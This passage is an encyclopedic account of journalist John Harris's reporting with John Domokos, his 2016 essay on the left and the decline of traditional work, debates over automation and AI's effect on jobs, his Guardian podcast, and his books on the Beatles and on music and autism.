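By then the coronavirus had made vox pops difficult, since the government was telling people to stay at home and keep apart, but Harris and Domokos carried on. Compass (2020), a left-of-centre campaign group that interviewed Harris for its podcast, recommended their latest films about the effect of lockdown on home life and jobs, a subject he was also writing about. The Orwell Foundation lists four pieces from the pandemic as their next Orwell entry. One was about hunger, another was about inequality in east London at the time of the Black Lives Matter protests, and the other two were about what people had lost in lockdown and those trying to fight a "hidden social crisis".

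This time Harris and Domokos won, on 25 June 2021, for the series "and associated writing", according to the Orwell Foundation's *John Harris and John Domokos win The Orwell Prize for Journalism 2021* (2021). Carrie Gracie, a former BBC China editor who chaired the judges, praised them for travelling the country and "listening so hard" to ordinary people. Another judge, the broadcaster Clive Myrie, said they had let people speak in their own words and shown inequalities that the pandemic exposed. He found the reports respectful towards people who were often disrespected for being poor.

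Gracie and Myrie praised how Harris and Domokos treated the people they met, and neither credited them with predicting anything. The pair dedicated the prize to the people in the videos. Harris called Orwell "a great influence and lodestar for us both". Three years earlier, Kennedy had recommended that writers like Harris read Orwell more closely.

Harris was still reporting in much the same way in spring 2025, though for audio. In *'Reform all the way'* (Harris, 2025), an episode of the Guardian podcast *Politics Weekly UK*, he went to Doncaster before the local elections to ask why people were turning away from Labour. He had visited 20 years earlier for *So Now Who Do We Vote For?*. Reform UK, led by the former UKIP leader Nigel Farage, won control of the council that week, while Labour narrowly kept the mayoralty.

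Harris and Domokos were still filming together in 2026. Domokos had earlier compared himself, in his interview with Cranston, to an ageing criminal in a heist film who wants to go straight but keeps coming back for "one last job". In their Guardian video *Why this Manchester byelection is a lesson in 21st century politics*, they visited a part of the city where Labour, Reform UK and the Greens were in a close contest, and met voters who saw their own lives and the future in two completely different ways. The Greens won the seat on 26 February, according to UK Parliament's *Gorton and Denton*, with Reform second. Labour came third, and its share of the vote halved to 25 per cent. The Guardian's summary of the video does not mention *Anywhere but Westminster*, so it is unclear whether the paper still uses the title.

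## Columns on work and technology, and later books on music, 2016 to 2026

Harris kept writing Guardian columns while he and Domokos made their films, and people he met on his travels often appeared in the columns. In 2016 he included several of them in a long argument about why the left was losing voters who had once seen Labour as the party of work.

### "Does the left have a future?"

The Guardian published the essay on 6 September 2016, less than three months after the referendum. Labour was in the middle of a leadership contest, which Corbyn won comfortably later that month, but Harris thought the party's problems went well beyond its leader. He argued that traditional work was fading, along with the left's "sacred notion" of the worker. More people had temporary jobs or worked for themselves, and a "drastic new age of automation" might come next. He also thought the right was leading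 a revolt against globalisation by appealing to place and belonging, and that voters were dividing among so many parties that none could expect to represent a majority.

Much of his evidence came from conversations. Outside a huge Tesco in Merthyr Tydfil, once a centre of iron and coal, a retired man told him in 2013 that in the past "a man wanted to be a working man", not to stack shelves. In Redcar, a steel town on the north-east coast, another man said he would never vote Labour "because I work". Two women in Nuneaton expected Labour to win the 2015 election because everyone on benefits would vote for it. (The Conservatives held Nuneaton with a bigger majority.)

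Harris wanted Labour to take more interest in people's lives outside work, rather than talk more about hard work. He proposed longer parental leave, adult education for its own sake, neighbourhood support networks and a shorter working week, perhaps with a three-day weekend. He also wanted Labour to accept proportional representation and govern in coalitions, though he expected that this would split the party. The man in Redcar, who resented people for not working, seems unlikely to have liked these ideas, especially the shorter working week.

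The next day, the blog From Arse to Elbow published a reply, *Common People* (2016), which called the idea of traditional work "ahistorical" because jobs are always changing. The blogger argued that factory drudgery and shelf-stacking had always been more typical of working-class life than mining or steelmaking, and that Harris should have known this from musicians' biographies, since Jarvis Cocker of Pulp had worked in a fishmonger's. Harris had given no example when he accused the left of wanting to roll back technological change. The blogger thought the nostalgia was Harris's own, and that he pictured the working class as former skilled workers whom deindustrialisation had left poor and suspicious of outsiders.

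The blogger was right about the history, and the figures for 2016 do not show a collapse of ordinary employment. Most workers still had a permanent job with an employer. About 6 per cent of British employees had temporary jobs, a smaller share than in the late 1990s. Self-employment had grown from about 12 per cent of workers in 2000 to 15 per cent, but it fell sharply during the pandemic.

Jobs have always changed, but new jobs don't necessarily help the towns that lost the old ones. If a steelworks closes in Redcar and the new jobs are in Leeds, or pay half as much, the national total can recover while Redcar doesn't. The blogger also thought work had become less secure, and used this to explain why young workers were joining Corbyn's Labour party. Harris and the blogger disagreed mainly about who had suffered. Harris wrote mostly about former industrial towns, while the blogger pointed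 out that insecure work had spread much further and that many working-class UKIP voters had never voted Labour.

The charge of nostalgia fits Harris's choice of interviewees better than it fits his politics. Retired men in Merthyr are bound to compare the present with the past, and he seems not to have challenged the comparison. But his support for three-day weekends and coalition government was not a call to return to the past.

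On party politics, the blogger looked right at first. The vote consolidated at the 2017 election, when Labour and the Conservatives together won 82 per cent, their highest combined share since 1970. Labour then lost Redcar to the Conservatives in 2019. By 2024 the two parties' combined share was below 60 per cent, yet Labour won a huge majority with about a third of the vote. The blogger had taken Corbyn's rise inside an old party as a sign of the British system's resilience. The resilient part may have been the voting system, which kept producing large majorities after voters had scattered much as Harris expected.

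The American economist Dean Baker objected to a different part of the essay. Harris had asked why firms that could check their order books every hour and "temporarily hire staff at the touch of a button" would offer anyone an agreement lasting years. Writing for CEPR (2016), a Washington think tank, Baker answered that employers could avoid such agreements because the government's austerity policies had made jobs scarce. He noted that British productivity had hardly grown between 2007 and 2014, though it would be expected to rise if new technology was transforming the workplace. He was also annoyed that Harris had dismissed Corbyn's plan for full employment as "either naive or dishonest", but he agreed with Harris about shorter working weeks.

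Baker was right that workers bargain better when they have other jobs to go to. But British unemployment had fallen below 5 per cent by the summer of 2016, and about 900,000 people still had zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no hours. Stagnant productivity also doesn't rule out Harris's explanation. Software that calculates the fewest workers a manager needs each day gives the employer more power over its workers, even if they produce no more per hour.

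### Automation and AI

In a column on automation in the spring of 2018, Harris again complained about the left's lack of ideas. Colin Hines (2018), of the Green New Deal Group, wrote to the Guardian to agree that the left had no comprehensive answer to the threat to jobs. He proposed that governments favour work that is hard to automate, such as health, education and care for the elderly, and pay people to make Britain's 30 million buildings energy-efficient. Some of the money would come from fairer taxes and local authority bonds.

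Social care has struggled to find workers. Even jobs that are safe from automation can pay too little to attract enough people. In March 2025, Harris spent a day with a care worker in Greater Manchester for his podcast. The episode summary on the Guardian's *Politics Weekly UK* page described a system at breaking point, partly because of a recruitment crisis.

In a later column, Harris discussed a book by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, almost certainly *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation and its opponents. Harris noticed that populist politicians talked constantly about trade and the European Union but hardly mentioned technology. He thought they might eventually propose slowing automation down to protect their supporters, which he opposed. The Industrial Revolution had caused great upheaval, but it had led to mass electricity and the internal combustion engine.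 He wanted governments to build houses, change education and introduce a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) or a system of basic social rights.

One populist, Donald Trump, did move in the direction Harris expected. In December 2024, as president-elect, he sided with American dockworkers who wanted to keep automated machinery out of the ports.

*John Harris' little misunderstanding*, published by the free-market Adam Smith Institute, replied to this column by arguing that trade is itself a technology. In an example borrowed from the economist David Friedman, if America sends corn to Japan and gets cars back, it has in effect found a machine for turning corn into cars. The reply concluded that governments should therefore treat trade and automation alike, letting both run their course and then dealing with any results people dislike. The writer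 thought Harris was suggesting much the same.

The comparison works well enough as economics, since a worker who loses a job to a robot is in much the same position as one who loses it to a foreign factory. But Harris was asking why politicians were furious about one and silent about the other, and Friedman's example doesn't explain that. Harris also wanted governments to do more than help people after they had lost their jobs. New houses and a different education system take years, so starting then would be too late for many of them.

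Harris and the institute agreed that automation makes people richer in the long run. Harris wrote that it would "surely be to everyone's benefit", which is too strong, because the gains can take longer than a working life to arrive. In early nineteenth-century Britain, ordinary wages lagged behind output for decades, and many handloom weavers died before the gains reached people like them. This delay is a good argument for the social programmes Harris wanted.

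Harris's own forecast is difficult to test because he wrote only that a drastic age of automation "may soon" arrive, and the replies to his columns quote no figure from him for job losses. Frey and Michael Osborne famously estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might be able to do, not predicting unemployment. By 2025 the United States had over 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

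Ten years after the essay, most workers had not experienced anything drastic. *Yes, AI could steal your job*, a June 2026 column in The Irish Times, said that very little was happening in the labour market overall, despite frequent headlines about AI layoffs at technology companies. It described employers hiring and firing few people and few workers quitting, as if everyone was holding their breath.

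Young workers showed more signs of trouble. *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an article by Garrison Lovely in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, cited payroll data analysed by Stanford economists and reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in just over a year. AI may not be the only cause, because employers in general were hiring few workers and people starting out depend on new vacancies.

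These figures are American and are weak evidence about Merthyr or Redcar. They also concern different people from the ones Harris had worried about most. He had described a "comfortable, culturally confident" middle class baffled by resentful former Labour voters, and had worried mostly about those voters. If the Stanford pattern holds, AI may be causing trouble first for the children of the middle class.

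It is unclear what Harris thinks about AI. He may have written several columns on it, but other publications clearly record only one article, *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'* (Harris, 2023), an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The interview covered bias in AI and in the technology industry, and discrimination she had faced.

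Fortune (2023) reported Gebru's remarks to the Guardian, in which she called the excitement about AI "a gold rush" and argued that the public had "agency" over what happened next. Her view of technology was more political than Harris's in 2016, when he criticised the left for treating technological change as the work of greedy capitalists. But interviewers often talk to people they disagree with, so the interview is poor evidence that Harris had changed his mind.

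His Guardian podcast doesn't settle the matter either, because his colleagues Pippa Crerar and Kiran Stacey presented *Could AI save the UK economy?*, its episode on the British government's hopes that AI would revive the economy.

### Political commentator and podcast presenter

Harris won Political Commentator of the Year at the National Press Awards for 2017. His publisher dates the prize to 2018, because the ceremony took place that March. According to the Society of Editors' *Financial Times crowned Newspaper of the Year at National Press Awards* (2018), the judges highly commended Stephen Bush, of the i and the New Statesman, and Marina Hyde, also of the Guardian. The society called Harris a "reporter", which was fair because he gathered so much of his commentary in the street. In December 2018 he wrote and presented *Tyranny of Story*, a four-part series for BBC Radio 4.

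Harris became a podcast presenter in 2022, when the Guardian relaunched *Politics Weekly*, which had been running since 2006, as *Politics Weekly UK*. The Guardian's trailer, *Coming 24 February* (2022), advertised voices from across the country and the political spectrum. Russia invaded Ukraine on the announced launch date. In a statement carried by Newsworks, the marketing body for British newspapers, Harris said he would try "to keep one foot in Westminster and one foot out" and hoped for some irreverence.

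Between early March and early May 2025, Harris presented nine episodes of *Politics Weekly UK*. He recorded two on the road, one with a care worker in Greater Manchester and the other with voters in Doncaster. In the other seven he talked to Guardian colleagues, usually joined by a politician, a former ambassador, a charity worker or someone else with expert knowledge. For an episode on child poverty he also spoke to a headteacher. The weekly programme followed the news, much of which that spring was about benefit cuts and Donald Trump's tariffs.

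By February 2026, the Guardian's *Politics Weekly UK* page listed Harris, Crerar and Stacey as the people analysing the week's news. Summaries of several episodes from that May and June mention other presenters but not Harris, though his publisher, Hachette, still described him as the podcast's host in August.

### Get Back and Maybe I'm Amazed

Harris never stopped writing about music and still contributes regularly to *Mojo*. In October 2021, four months after he and Domokos won the Orwell Prize, the Beatles' company published *Get Back*, an illustrated companion to Peter Jackson's documentary series of the same name. Both cover January 1969, when the Beatles rehearsed and recorded new songs in front of a film crew, George Harrison walked out for several days, and the band played its last public concert on the roof of its office.

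Headline credits Harris with turning 60 hours of recorded conversation into the book. In 1994 he had been in the room for a band's taped argument and had joined in, but this time he was selecting from conversations he hadn't witnessed, much as a film editor would. Since the book was authorised, the Beatles' company had an interest in the result. The sessions had a reputation for misery, largely because of the 1970 film *Let It Be*, and readers who want to know how accurate the book's happier version is also need the recordings.

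His next book, *Maybe I'm Amazed*, was more personal. Published by John Murray in spring 2025, it is about music and his autistic son, James. In a Substack post reproduced on Compass's podcast page for the book, Harris explained that he first felt the urge to write it soon after the 2019 general election. He had considered a book about what had happened to Britain since the referendum, but the story was too "grim and relentless" to live with for as long as a book would take, and it showed no sign of ending. After reporting on so much anger, he found that "what I really wanted to write about was human happiness. And music."

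Harris gave up the idea of writing a political book, 20 years after *So Now Who Do We Vote For?*, but he continued his columns, films and podcast.

The subtitle is *A Story of Love and Connection in Ten Songs*. Harris describes how music by the Beatles, Kraftwerk, Funkadelic, the Velvet Underground and Amy Winehouse became part of his son's life and a way for the two of them to connect. The book also deals with the difficulty of raising an autistic child in a prejudiced world. He argues that neurodivergent people, who think and perceive in less common ways and include autistic people, have a largely hidden history of creativity in music, and that this history helps to explain why notes, chords and lyrics affect people so strongly.

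Some research supports a link between autism and musical perception. In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Pamela Heaton and her colleagues found that autistic children with no musical training were better than other children at identifying and remembering single notes. This doesn't mean that every autistic person is musical. The historical part of the argument is harder to test, because diagnosing a musician from interviews and anecdotes is risky, and an unusual way of working can have many causes.

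In the Literary Review, D. J. Taylor wrote that the book's real subject was a teenager whom music had influenced "in ways that his parents are still only beginning to appreciate". Taylor thought Harris's years in the music press would have entitled him to write a conventional memoir of tour buses and famous acquaintances, but the book contains only a few such stories.

Harris discussed the book on a Compass podcast and on the Guardian's *Today in Focus* in April 2025. The *Today in Focus* episode also covered the stereotypes autistic people face. The Green Man music festival in Wales also put him on its programme with *Music and Autism*, a talk about the book.
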